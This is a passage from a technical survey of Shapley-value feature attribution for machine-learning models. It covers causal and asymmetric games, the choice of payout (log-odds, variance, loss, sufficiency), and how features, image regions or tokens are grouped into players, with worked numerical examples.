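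In the linear example, X₂ = 0.8X₁ + U, where U is everything else that affects X₂. The explained input (1,1) has U = 0.2, and we take zero as the reference for both X₁ and U. The arrow from X₁ to X₂ gets 0.8, the arrow from U to X₂ gets 0.2, and the arrow from X₂ to the model gets 1. The marginal attributions, 0 and 1, come only from the arrows that enter the model, while the asymmetric ones, 0.8 and 0.2, come only from the arrows that leave X₁ and U, which are an earlier stage of the same process.

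Wang and colleagues applied Shapley Flow to a model of mortality trained on a US health survey of 9,932 people. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old, the conditional game gave age an attribution of −0.26, as if being older were protective. The person's magnesium level suggested an age above 40, so learning the true age afterwards lowered the predicted risk. The marginal and asymmetric attributions of age were 0.10 and 0.16. Shapley Flow traced the difference to the effect of age on blood pressure. Wang and colleagues described their causal graph as an oversimplification for illustration.

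An explanation made of arrows is harder to read than a list of features, and adding up each feature's outgoing arrows counts some effects twice. In the linear example, that would give 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives attributions that add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. The method starts from the average output and switches arrows one at a time to carry the explained values. It always switches the arrows into a feature before the arrows out of it. A feature's attribution is the sum of the contributions of its outgoing arrows. In the linear example, the attributions are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as asymmetric values.

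The two methods differ when a feature also acts on the model directly. Suppose that, in the hiring example, sex affects lifting ability and nothing else links the two. The applicant is again the man who lifts well, and being male is credited first.

| Method | Male-only model | Model that needs both | Model that hires every good lifter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.10 and 0 | 0.078 and 0.422 | 0.028 and 0.472 |
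| Asymmetric | 0.10 and 0 | 0.056 and 0.444 | 0.056 and 0.444 |
| Edge intervention | 0.10 and 0 | 0.070 and 0.430 | 0.056 and 0.444 |

All three give lifting no credit under the male-only model, unlike the conditional game, because becoming a better lifter doesn't change anyone's sex. They also give sex some credit under the model that hires every good lifter, which the marginal game does not. Asymmetric values, like those of the conditional game they use, are the same for the last two models. Edge intervention gives the two models different values, because the arrow from sex to the model may come after the arrow from lifting.

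Sun and colleagues' case for their method is weaker than it looks. In their main example, X₂ is X₁ plus independent noise, the output is the larger of the two features, and the input being explained is (1, 2). They obtain 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂ and argue that x₁ should get more credit. But they set v(∅) to 0, the output for a reference of zero, while averaging over the noise for the other coalitions. Setting v(∅) to the average output, 1, gives each feature 0.5.

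They also report much smaller errors than rival methods. For a neural network on census data, for example, their error was 0.12 and the causal game's was 0.21. But the benchmark comes from splitting each feature into a separate copy for each of its arrows, which assumes that arrows are the right players. Their objection that Shapley Flow ignores a feature's own contribution doesn't apply to the version that Wang and colleagues tested, which gives every feature a separate source of noise, like U above.

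### When the graph is wrong or unknown

Frye and colleagues accept that a full causal model is exceedingly rare in machine learning, where datasets can have thousands of features. More data may not help, because all four relationships in the table for the linear example can produce the same joint distribution. No sample of the two features can distinguish these relationships, yet the causal attribution of x₁ is 0.4 under two of them and 0 under the others. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the graph from data with the PC algorithm, which looks for patterns of conditional independence. Two correlated features alone have no such pattern that would reveal the direction of the arrow between them.

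Mistakes in the graph carry over into the explanation. In the linear example, reversing the arrow from X₁ to X₂ changes the causal attribution of x₁ from 0.4 to 0 and the asymmetric one from 0.8 to 0. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which presents a related gradient-based method, reports that removing or reversing true arrows in tests made attributions worse, while adding false ones did little harm. False arrows should also do little harm in the causal game if the data show that their effects are close to zero, but even then they can distort asymmetric values, as the example with two independent features shows.

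Some sensitivity to the graph is desirable. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) calls the graph "a modeling input rather than an observed ground truth" but adds that a method that uses a graph should respond when the graph's meaning changes substantially. Users can compute attributions under each graph they consider plausible and check which conclusions hold under all of them. Part of the causal order is often known with confidence. For example, age and native country come before education and occupation.

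Another objection is that the result describes the world as well as the model. If X₁ stopped affecting X₂, the causal attribution of x₁ would fall from 0.4 to 0 without any change to the model. *cc-Shapley* (2026) reports that causal Shapley values gave a negative attribution to a suppressor, which is a feature that helps a model by correcting another feature. The paper treats this as an error. It is one if we want to know what affects the real outcome, but the attribution may correctly describe the model, which does use the suppressor.

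### Do the other games avoid causal assumptions?

Defenders of causal methods reply that leaving out the graph doesn't avoid causal assumptions. Heskes and colleagues prove that the causal game is the same as the marginal game if hidden common causes produce all the correlations between features, and the same as the conditional game if mutual influence produces them all. Wang and colleagues write that existing methods "already implicitly make causal assumptions". Rozenfeld, who prefers the marginal game to the conditional one, agrees that methods without a graph rely on implicit assumptions instead, and welcomes attempts to make them explicit.

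The reply succeeds against anyone who interprets marginal or conditional attributions as effects of changing something in the world. They would take a marginal attribution of zero for x₁ to mean that changing X₁ wouldn't change the prediction, which is false if X₁ causes X₂. The reply doesn't succeed against someone who asks only how the model responds to its inputs, or what can be inferred about its output from the features, because neither question depends on why the features are correlated. For example, an auditor doesn't need a causal graph to find out whether a lender's model uses sex, but an applicant needs one to find out whether another qualification would change the lender's decision, because the qualification might also raise their income.

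## Which quantity the game pays out

Do-Shapley values use the real outcome as the game's payoff instead of the model's output. Many other payoffs are possible, and changing the payoff can change how the features rank even if we fill in absent features the same way.

### Log-odds or probability

Many classifiers compute a score on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then convert it to a probability p. An analyst can explain either number. Suppose a classifier with three features gives these outputs in a baseline game.

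| Coalition | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The Shapley formula then gives the attributions below. In the last row, a coalition's value is the decision of someone who acts only if the probability is at least 0.9, so it is either 1 or 0.

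| Payout | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.33 | 1.83 | 3.83 |
| Probability | 0.198 | 0.085 | 0.216 |
| Decision at 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |

Feature 2 ranks above feature 1 in log-odds, far below it in probability, and level with it for the decision. With three players, the gap between the two features simplifies to

φ₁ − φ₂ = ½ [ v({1}) − v({2}) ] + ½ [ v({1,3}) − v({2,3}) ]

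Feature 1 is better than feature 2 by 1 unit of log-odds when each is alone, but feature 2 is better by 2 units when each is alongside feature 3. Converting to probability reverses which advantage is larger. The conversion curve is steep near 0.5 and almost flat near 1, so the 1-unit advantage becomes 0.231 and the 2-unit advantage becomes only 0.006.

An increasing linear transformation can't reverse the order of two features, because it multiplies every marginal contribution by the same positive factor. In a two-player game, no increasing transformation can reverse the order, because the difference between the two Shapley values is v({1}) − v({2}).

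When a game averages over references, the result also depends on whether one converts log-odds to probabilities before or after averaging. Log-odds of −4 and 6 average to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, but converting them first gives probabilities that average to 0.51.

Whether probability or log-odds is the better scale depends on the use. A patient would hardly care whether a risk is 99.3% or 99.9%, but an insurer who pays only for the exceptions might care a lot, because the exceptions fall from 0.7% to 0.1% of cases. Log-odds show that difference more clearly than probabilities do.

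Some models have several outputs, such as the biological ages of the heart, brain and liver. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove that any rule that lets one output affect another's attributions violates a Shapley axiom, so each output needs its own attribution. The game's value can still be a combination of outputs, such as the heart's age minus the liver's. By linearity, each feature's attribution is then its attribution for the heart's age minus its attribution for the liver's.

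In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, and the game can pay out the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, or the agent's predictions of those outcomes. A low fuel reading, for example, might lower the reward an agent expects without changing what it does next. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) separate the three quantities in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, and argue that earlier researchers often confused them and never explained outcomes.

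### Predictions, variance, loss and fit

The games in earlier sections mostly pay out one prediction. Other games describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. In 2014 the statistician Art Owen proposed dividing the variance of the output, and the resulting attributions have the name Shapley effects. SAGE, a method from 2020, divides the reduction in the model's prediction error. Covert and Lee define its game with a loss function ℓ, which measures how far a prediction is from the true outcome Y. With conditional averages for the absent features, these two games are

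Variance: v(S) = Var( E[ f(X) | X_S ] )

Loss: v(S) = −E[ ℓ( E[ f(X) | X_S ], Y ) ]

A fourth kind of game pays out goodness of fit and retrains the model for every coalition, as Lipovetsky and Conklin did with R².

A model with one feature is enough to distinguish all four quantities, and it avoids any question of how to handle correlated features. Let X be standard normal, let the true outcome be Y = X, and let the loss be squared error.

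| Model | One prediction, at x = 1 | Variance | Loss reduction | R² after refitting a regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f = 2x | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| f = 3x | 3 | 9 | −3 | 1 |

The model f = 2x overreacts to its feature so much that its squared error is no better than that of always predicting the average. The feature therefore gets zero in the loss game, although it is the only thing the model uses. For f = 3x the feature makes the predictions worse, and its attribution is negative. The variance game can't distinguish good use of a feature from bad use, so it gives the worst model's feature the most credit. Refitting gives 1 every time because it throws away the model we wanted to explain. (When the forest on the drug-use data was accurate, retraining made little difference.)

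The variance and loss games agree in the first row, as they do for squared error whenever the model predicts the true average outcome for every input. Under that condition, no attribution in the loss game can be negative. A clearly negative SAGE attribution is therefore a sign that the model has learned something wrong, though not necessarily about that feature. For example, suppose f = 3x₂ and Y = X₂, and an unused feature x₁ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₂. Then x₁ gets −0.96 because it partly predicts the model's output, which is three times too large.

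In the single-prediction game, by contrast, a negative attribution means only that the feature lowered this output on average over the orders in which features can join the coalition. It does not show whether the feature made the prediction better or worse.

### What a zero means

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several things an attribution of zero could mean. The model's function might ignore the feature, the feature might add no information to the other features, leaving it out might not raise the lowest achievable error, or intervening on it might not change the outcome. The paper examines which of these claims a zero from each method can support.

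A dummy player always gets zero, but a feature can also get zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel, as with the hour of the day in the bicycle example. Even without cancellation, a zero in the single-prediction game applies to only one input. For f = 3x, the feature gets zero at x = 0 because 0 is the average value of x.

The variance game is safer here because knowing more features never lowers the variance they account for, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel out. A Shapley effect of zero therefore means that the feature never helps predict the model's output, whichever other features are known. R² from a refitted least-squares regression has the same advantage on the data used for fitting, because an extra predictor can't make the fit worse.

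Raskutti and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of expecting a zero attribution for every feature that could be left out. In their example, X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and X₃ affects Y, with fresh noise at each step. Once X₃ is known, the other two add nothing to the prediction of Y. Let X₁ and each noise term have variance 1, and let the model be f = x₃. The loss game with squared error then has 3 units to divide, and the attributions are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. X₁ and X₂ together receive more than a third of the total, even though the model uses neither.

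In their simulations, SAGE did worse than every other method they tried on chains like this one, but that ranking depends on the question being asked. By their definitions, X₁ is irrelevant once X₃ is known, although it is associated with Y and is a cause of it.

An alternative called MinShap replaces the average of a feature's marginal contributions with the smallest one. In the chain it gives 0, 0 and 1. These values correctly identify X₃ but no longer add up to 3. MinShap fails for features that work only in combination. If the outcome depends on the product of two independent features with mean zero, neither helps alone, so MinShap assigns both a value of zero. In the simulations it gave zero to every feature on two datasets of this type.

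### Uncertainty and robustness

Information-theoretic games, which David Watson and colleagues studied in 2023, can show which features make a model sure of its prediction. A simple version pays out the entropy of the predicted probability, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and falls to 0 when the model is certain.

For the classifier with three features, the attributions are −0.24, −0.18 and −0.57 bits. A negative attribution means that the feature reduced the uncertainty, which is usually desirable. A feature with an attribution of zero can still have a large effect on the prediction. For example, if a feature moves the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, it reverses the prediction but leaves the entropy unchanged.

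"Robustness" needs more care, because the word has several meanings. Pelegrina and Siraj (2022), in *Shapley value-based approaches to explain the robustness of classifiers in machine learning*, mean good performance across all the thresholds at which one might turn a probability into a decision. Their measure is the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It does not measure resistance to altered inputs. They retrain the classifier on each coalition and set

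v(S) = AUC of the classifier trained on S − 0.5

since random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. If the full classifier reaches 0.95, the features share 0.45. Pelegrina and Siraj also divide single points of the underlying curve. At a threshold where the classifier catches 85% of positives and wrongly flags 25% of negatives, the features share 0.60.

They suggest using the results to select features. Removing one with a negative attribution may improve the classifier, and removing one with an attribution near zero saves computation. This is risky advice. Suppose the AUC on test data is 0.70 with feature 1 alone, 0.40 with feature 2 alone and 0.75 with both. Feature 2 then gets

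½ [0.40 − 0.50] + ½ [0.75 − 0.70] = −0.025

yet removing it would lower the AUC from 0.75 to 0.70. Anyone deciding whether to drop one feature should compare the classifier with and without it, which takes a single retraining.

### Games built from logical sufficiency

João Marques-Silva and several co-authors have argued since 2023 that the usual payout is itself the problem. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a set of features sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their values in the instance being explained guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. They call a feature irrelevant to the prediction if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

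*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) presents the clearest case against standard scores, using a small regression tree. The four possible inputs are equally likely, and the explained input is (1,1).

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

As long as x₁ = 1, the output is 1 and x₂ makes no difference. But the average outputs are v(∅) = 0.75, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1.25 and v({1,2}) = 1, so

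φ₁ = ½ [1 − 0.75] + ½ [1 − 1.25] = 0

φ₂ = ½ [1.25 − 0.75] + ½ [1 − 1] = 0.25

The feature that determines the prediction gets no credit, and the irrelevant feature gets all of it. Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional games agree, so switching between them doesn't help. Using a single reference doesn't reliably help either. For example, with (0,0) as the reference, the attributions are 0.5 and 1.

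The standard scores don't help a user who wants to know what this prediction depends on, because changing x₂ leaves the output the same. They are correct as a measure of something else. Someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 should expect a higher output than someone who knows nothing, and x₂'s score of 0.25 reflects this. The score for x₁ is zero because its 0.5 against the reference (0,0) cancels its −0.5 against (0,1).

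Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley value but change the game. In their sufficiency game, v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the tree, the Shapley values are then 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The idea comes from measuring voting power, where a coalition of parties either wins or loses, and a party gets credit when it turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two parties form a majority, so each has a third of the power.

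In the sufficiency game, no attribution is negative, and a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The game also works for classes that have no numerical order, and relabelling the outputs doesn't change the attributions. However, the attributions add up to 1 whatever the prediction is, so they don't explain its size.

Numerical outputs also require a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. Létoffé and colleagues state a tolerance of 0.5 for the tree, but by their definition the output of 1.5 would then count as the same as 1, so fixing x₂ alone would be sufficient and each feature would get ½. Their result needs a smaller tolerance. Rescaling can matter here too, because log-odds of 5 and 7 are far apart while their probabilities differ by less than 0.01.

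### How well the sufficiency game works

One objection is that the counterexamples are toy examples whose outputs were chosen to produce the desired scores. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that exact Shapley values can't realistically be computed for complex classifiers, and reports misleading scores for some publicly available classifiers. A constructed counterexample is still valid, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

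Létoffé and colleagues ran SHAP on every input of six small decision trees from their earlier work, 112 cases in all. In 43 of them, SHAP gave some irrelevant feature a larger score, ignoring signs, than some relevant one. When they replaced each tree's output with 1 if it matched the explained prediction and 0 if it didn't, then ran SHAP again, no such cases remained. This simple fix isn't guaranteed to work, because models with only two outputs can also produce misleading scores.

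The full sufficiency game is harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing it is NP-hard for some families of classifiers whose standard scores can be computed quickly, so no efficient method is known for those families. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) therefore checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features also has the same prediction.

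The choice of sample brings back the dispute about unused features. For the man who lifts well, the sufficiency game gives the following attributions, with the credit for being male listed first.

| Inputs checked | Male-only model | Model that needs both | Model that hires every good lifter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four possible inputs | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 0 and 1 |
| Actual applicants only | ½ and ½ | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

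If we check only actual applicants, lifting gets half the credit under a model that ignores it, as it does in the conditional game.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their scores with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits, using the inputs that SHAP had sampled. The rankings of the top five features had almost nothing in common. This shows only that the two games differ, because the comparison had no independent standard for which ranking was right. The researchers nevertheless call it conclusive evidence of SHAP's flaws. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still describes the use of Shapley values in explanation as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

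Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) accepted the criticism, but instead of using the Shapley value, they score features directly from the minimal sufficient sets in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*. In their example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than $50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who meets every condition, the minimal sufficient sets are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {balance}. The table compares their three scoring rules with the Shapley value of the sufficiency game.

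| Rule | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel: number of minimal sets that contain the feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan–Packel: each set counts as 1 divided by its size | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Responsibility: 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

Simple counting doesn't show that a good credit score is enough by itself while age is not. Each of the three rules has its own uniqueness theorem, so again we can't use the axioms to choose between them.

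### A recipe with three steps

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, put these decisions in order:

1. Choose a quantity of interest, such as one prediction or the variance of the model's output.
2. Choose a value function that equals this quantity when all the features are present.
3. Choose an allocation rule that divides the whole quantity among the features.

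They consider the value function the most important choice, because no allocation rule can correct a bad one. They require only that the allocation rule satisfy efficiency, and consider the other Shapley axioms a weak justification in this setting. This order is sensible, but the second step omits the choice of reference, which also helps determine the total to be divided.

To show the effect of the second step, Il Idrissi and colleagues take f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated features. Conditional averages produce attributions that contain many correlation terms. A newer value function, based on a different kind of projection, gives x₁ + x₁x₂/2 to the first feature and x₂ + x₁x₂/2 to the second, which they find more faithful to the formula. For this model, however, the ordinary baseline game with reference (0,0) gives the same attributions.

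The third step, choosing the rule that divides the payout, can matter more than their ranking suggests. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent, and let an unused third feature have a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. All three features are standard normal. In the variance game, the Shapley shares are 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16. The proportional marginal effects rule gives 0.50, 0.50 and 0, because it divides the variance according to what sets of features add when they arrive last, and the unused feature adds nothing when it arrives last. But if the correlation were perfect, x₁ would also add nothing when it arrived last, and no rule based only on the values of the coalitions could distinguish the used feature from its copy.

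## Which features count as players

A game needs a list of players, and the columns of a model's input are only one possible list. Splitting a feature, merging several features or adding a copy of one can shift credit among the features even if the model's predictions stay the same.

### Copies of a feature

Kumar and colleagues object that redundant features change the results of the conditional game. An example without redundant features gives a baseline for measuring this change. Let f = A × B, where A and B are independent with mean zero, and let the explained input be (1,1). The output is 1 and the average output is 0. Knowing one feature leaves the expected output at 0, because the other averages to zero. So v({A}) = v({B}) = 0 and v({A,B}) = 1, and each feature gets ½.

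Now add a third player C, an exact copy of B. Knowing C is as good as knowing B, so a coalition is worth 1 if it contains A and at least one of the copies, and 0 otherwise. A raises the value from 0 to 1 whenever it joins second or third, which happens in four of the six orders. B does so only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The attributions are therefore

φ(A) = 2/3, φ(B) = φ(C) = 1/6

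B's credit falls from 1/2 to 1/6, and B and C together get only 1/3. If the players include k identical copies of B, counting B itself, A gets k/(k + 1) and each copy gets 1/(k(k + 1)).

Suppose B is a protected attribute such as sex, and C is a perfect proxy for it. An auditor who lists only A and B as players reports that sex accounts for half of the output. An auditor who also lists C reports a sixth for the same predictions. A lender that wanted to reduce sex's reported share could list nine perfect proxies and bring it down to 1/110. Imperfect proxies also reduce the share, but by less. If B and C are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and C also equals 1, then A gets 0.65, B gets 0.20 and C gets 0.15.

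Adding a copy of one feature can raise, lower or leave unchanged the credit given to another. In f = A × B, A contributes only after B or its copy has joined. A copy of B makes this more likely, so A's credit rises. The opposite happens when a bank approves anyone who has either large savings or a guarantor, both very rare, and the applicant has both. Whichever feature joins first gets nearly all the credit, so each gets about 1/2. With a copy of the guarantor column, each of the three players gets about 1/3, so the credit for savings falls and the guarantor's total rises to about 2/3. In f = A + B, a copy of B leaves A's credit unchanged.

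In the marginal game, a duplicate feature that the model ignores gets zero credit and doesn't change the credit of the other features. But a model trained on both copies may use both. Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1, and B always equals C. The models A × B and A × B × C then give the same output on every real input. Yet when all three features are 1 and the reference is all zeros, the baseline game gives A a credit of 1/2 under the first model and 1/3 under the second.

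If B causes C, asymmetric Shapley values give C nothing. Averaging equally over all orders in which B precedes C gives A 2/3 and B 1/3, although Kumar and colleagues state that A and B keep their original shares in this case.

### Merging features into one player

An auditor can avoid the problem by treating B and C as a single player. In the first example, that player gets 1/2, while the separate attributions of B and C add up to only 1/3, so merging features is not the same as summing their attributions.

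The simple games from the uniqueness proof, in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains all of some set T and 0 otherwise, show when the results differ. If T has a members inside the group and b outside it, the group's credit is

Sum of the members' attributions: a/(a + b)

Group as one player: 1/(1 + b)

These are equal only if a = 1 or b = 0. Since every game is a sum of multiples of these simple games, the two methods can differ only if at least two members of the group interact with something outside it. The two methods agree in the marginal game if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group.

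A categorical feature often enters a model as several yes-or-no columns, one per category, and it is usually right to merge them into one player. If the columns for a person's region are separate players, some coalitions describe someone who lives in two regions or in none. The columns' attributions can also be arbitrary. Suppose a linear model adds 0 for living in the north and 3 for living in the south, and we compare a southern applicant with a northern reference. The north column gets 0 and the south column gets 3. Adding 10 to both coefficients and subtracting 10 from the intercept leaves every real prediction unchanged, but the attributions become −10 and 13. If region is a single player, it gets 3 in both cases.

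Another reason to merge correlated features is that it can remove the disagreement between the marginal and conditional games at the group level. If each group is independent of all the others, both games give the same value to every coalition of whole groups. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes building groups from the dependence between features as common practice. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ with correlation 0.8, the pair gets 1 in both games at (1,1), but the merged result no longer shows that the model ignores x₁. Merging sex and lifting ability in the hiring example would likewise hide whether the model uses sex, which an auditor wants to know.

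### The Owen value

In 1977, the mathematician Guillermo Owen proposed a way to keep both levels, the groups and their members. The groups arrive in random order, and the members of each group arrive consecutively, also in random order. A player's Owen value is its average marginal contribution over these orders.

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six players in the groups {1,2}, {3,4,5} and {6}. The ordinary Shapley value for player 1 uses all 32 coalitions that player 1 could join. The Owen value uses only eight, because players 3, 4 and 5 must be all present or all absent.

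For f = A × B with the copy C, four rules give these attributions in the conditional game:

| Rule | A | B | C | B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, without C | ½ | ½ | – | – |
| Shapley value, with C | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Owen value, B and C grouped | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Banzhaf value, with C | ¾ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

Under the Owen value, a group's total equals what the group would get if it were a single player. Adding more perfect proxies for sex would therefore not change the total, as long as the auditor puts them in the same group as sex, but the figure for sex alone would still shrink.

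The Banzhaf value in the last row averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions with equal weight. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) notes that two players' Banzhaf values always add up to the value they would get as one merged player. The Banzhaf value needs no list of groups, but it gives up efficiency. Here the attributions add up to 1.25, although the difference to explain is 1, and A's credit still rises from ½ to ¾ when C is added as a player.

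### Groups hidden in a network

Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's fast method for neural networks, applies the Shapley value to one layer at a time and passes the credit backwards. Sundararajan and Najmi use the function x₁x₂x₃ to show that the result depends on how a network computes its output. If every feature is 1 in the explained input and 0 in the reference, the baseline game for the whole function gives each feature 1/3.

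Suppose a network first computes x₁x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃. The last step has two players, the product x₁x₂ and the feature x₃, and each gets ½. The method then splits the product's half equally between x₁ and x₂, so each gets ¼. If the network computes x₂x₃ first instead, x₁ gets ½, and x₂ and x₃ get ¼ each.

| How the network computes the product | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
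| (x₁x₂)x₃ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Shapley value of the whole function | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first row equals the Owen value with x₁ and x₂ grouped, and the second equals the Owen value with x₂ and x₃ grouped. But here the grouping comes from the network's internal arrangement, which may be an arbitrary design choice.

### Regions and objects in images

The amount of computation required often determines which parts of an image count as players. Muschalik and colleagues' benchmark evaluates every coalition only for games with at most 16 players, since 16 players already form 65,536 coalitions. The players in its image games are therefore 14 irregular regions, or 9 or 16 square patches.

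Hierarchies of regions allow finer detail. The SHAP package repeatedly halves an image into rectangles and computes Owen values for the resulting groups of pixels. Rashid and colleagues instead build the groups by merging neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so the groups' borders tend to follow the objects. Both methods use a fixed number of model evaluations to split the regions with the most credit, then divide the credit of each unsplit region equally among its pixels.

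In a user study, twenty people each ranked four explanations for each of four photographs by how well the explanations helped them understand the prediction. The explanation based on colour regions came first in 51% of the rankings and the one based on rectangles in 6%, although both explained the same network and used the same grey for absent regions.

People may prefer explanations that trace the object, whether or not the network relies on it. On this network, the rectangles did slightly better when the researchers added pixels in order of attribution and measured how quickly the score rose, but the colour regions did better when the researchers removed pixels. Rashid and colleagues also tested an artificial model that outputs the visible fraction of an object, so the correct attributions are known. Colour regions did better on this model for the same number of evaluations. Pixels don't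 interact in it, so both hierarchies would give the same attributions if they split every region down to single pixels, and the colour regions' only advantage is speed. Pixels do interact in a real network, so the choice of regions can affect the attributions however long the computation runs.

When the players are whole objects, one must still decide how to hide an object. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) compared three ways to do this for models that answer questions about photographs. The first masks the object along its outline, which leaves a recognisable silhouette. The second covers the object with a rectangular box, which hides the silhouette but can also cover neighbouring objects. The third uses a box but leaves the other objects visible. The table shows how often the right object received the most credit with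 each method.

| Model | Outline | Box | Box that spares other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 59.6% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision | 49.8% | 50.8% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 49.3% | 43.9% | 49.8% |

Always choosing the most central object would score 37.5%. The object counted as correct is the one GPT-4o named when it wrote the question, so the figures measure agreement with GPT-4o about what matters. A model could have based its answer on something else in the picture. The figures still show that changing only the hiding method can change which object ranks first.

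### Tokens, words and sentences

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists tokens, spans, sentences and whole documents among the possible players, and notes that one must choose the level of detail in advance.

Single tokens can be poor players. For example, removing the token "5" from "Age: 50" in a prompt gives the model an age of 0. *TabSHAP* (2026) therefore treats each table field, both name and value, as one player and removes it whole.

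Some parts of a prompt may not be players. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), the players are the image patches and the tokens of the question, while the answer instruction and the formatting around the conversation stay in place for every coalition. This keeps the explanation focused on the question, but the fixed parts can't receive credit even if they influence the answer. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) cites earlier work in which seemingly uninformative parts of a prompt had a disproportionate effect on a model's decisions.

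The difference between summing and merging matters especially for sentences. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes a sentence's credit by summing the Shapley values of its tokens. Suppose an answer requires every token of two sentences, one with 4 tokens and the other with 16. Summing gives the longer sentence 80% of the credit only because it has more tokens, while treating each sentence as one player gives them 50% each. *TokenShapley* also sums over the tokens of the model's response. Linearity does justify this sum, because each response token defines a separate game with the same players.

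Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, tested a method in which only content words, such as nouns and verbs, are players. They wrote 240 instructions meant to trigger gender stereotypes, each ending with "You are a woman" or "You are a man". With content words as players, the gender word ranked in the top two in over 50% of cases for all three models. With TokenSHAP, an earlier method that makes every token a player, it ranked in the top two in under 10%. Part of this gap arises because a word is more likely to rank in the top two when there are fewer players.

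Their test on film reviews avoids this problem by removing the top-ranked word from each review and measuring how much the predicted probability of the original sentiment changes.

| Players, and treatment of absent words | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, deleted | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| Content words, deleted | 0.281 | 0.247 |
| Content words, neutral replacements | 0.252 | 0.253 |
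| Content words, antonyms | 0.297 | 0.232 |
| Random choice of word | 0.132 | 0.133 |

Treating all tokens as players worked best for Gemma, which Amara and colleagues attribute to its reliance on words like "not" and "without". These words can't get credit when only content words are players. In that setting, replacing absent words with antonyms worked best for Gemma, while neutral replacements worked best for Mistral. On prompts designed to make Mistral produce harmful answers, however, deleting absent content words gave the best ranking. Removing the top-ranked word then cut the attacks' success rate from 46% to 24%, compared with 28% for neutral replacements and 31% with all tokens as players.

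Amara and colleagues score each word by taking the average value of the sampled coalitions that contain it and subtracting the average value of those that don't. These scores are not strictly Shapley values. If every coalition is equally likely to be sampled, they estimate the Banzhaf value.

### What an absent token is

Researchers make tokens absent in at least four ways:

- Delete the token. This moves the later tokens to new positions and can change how the remaining text splits into tokens.
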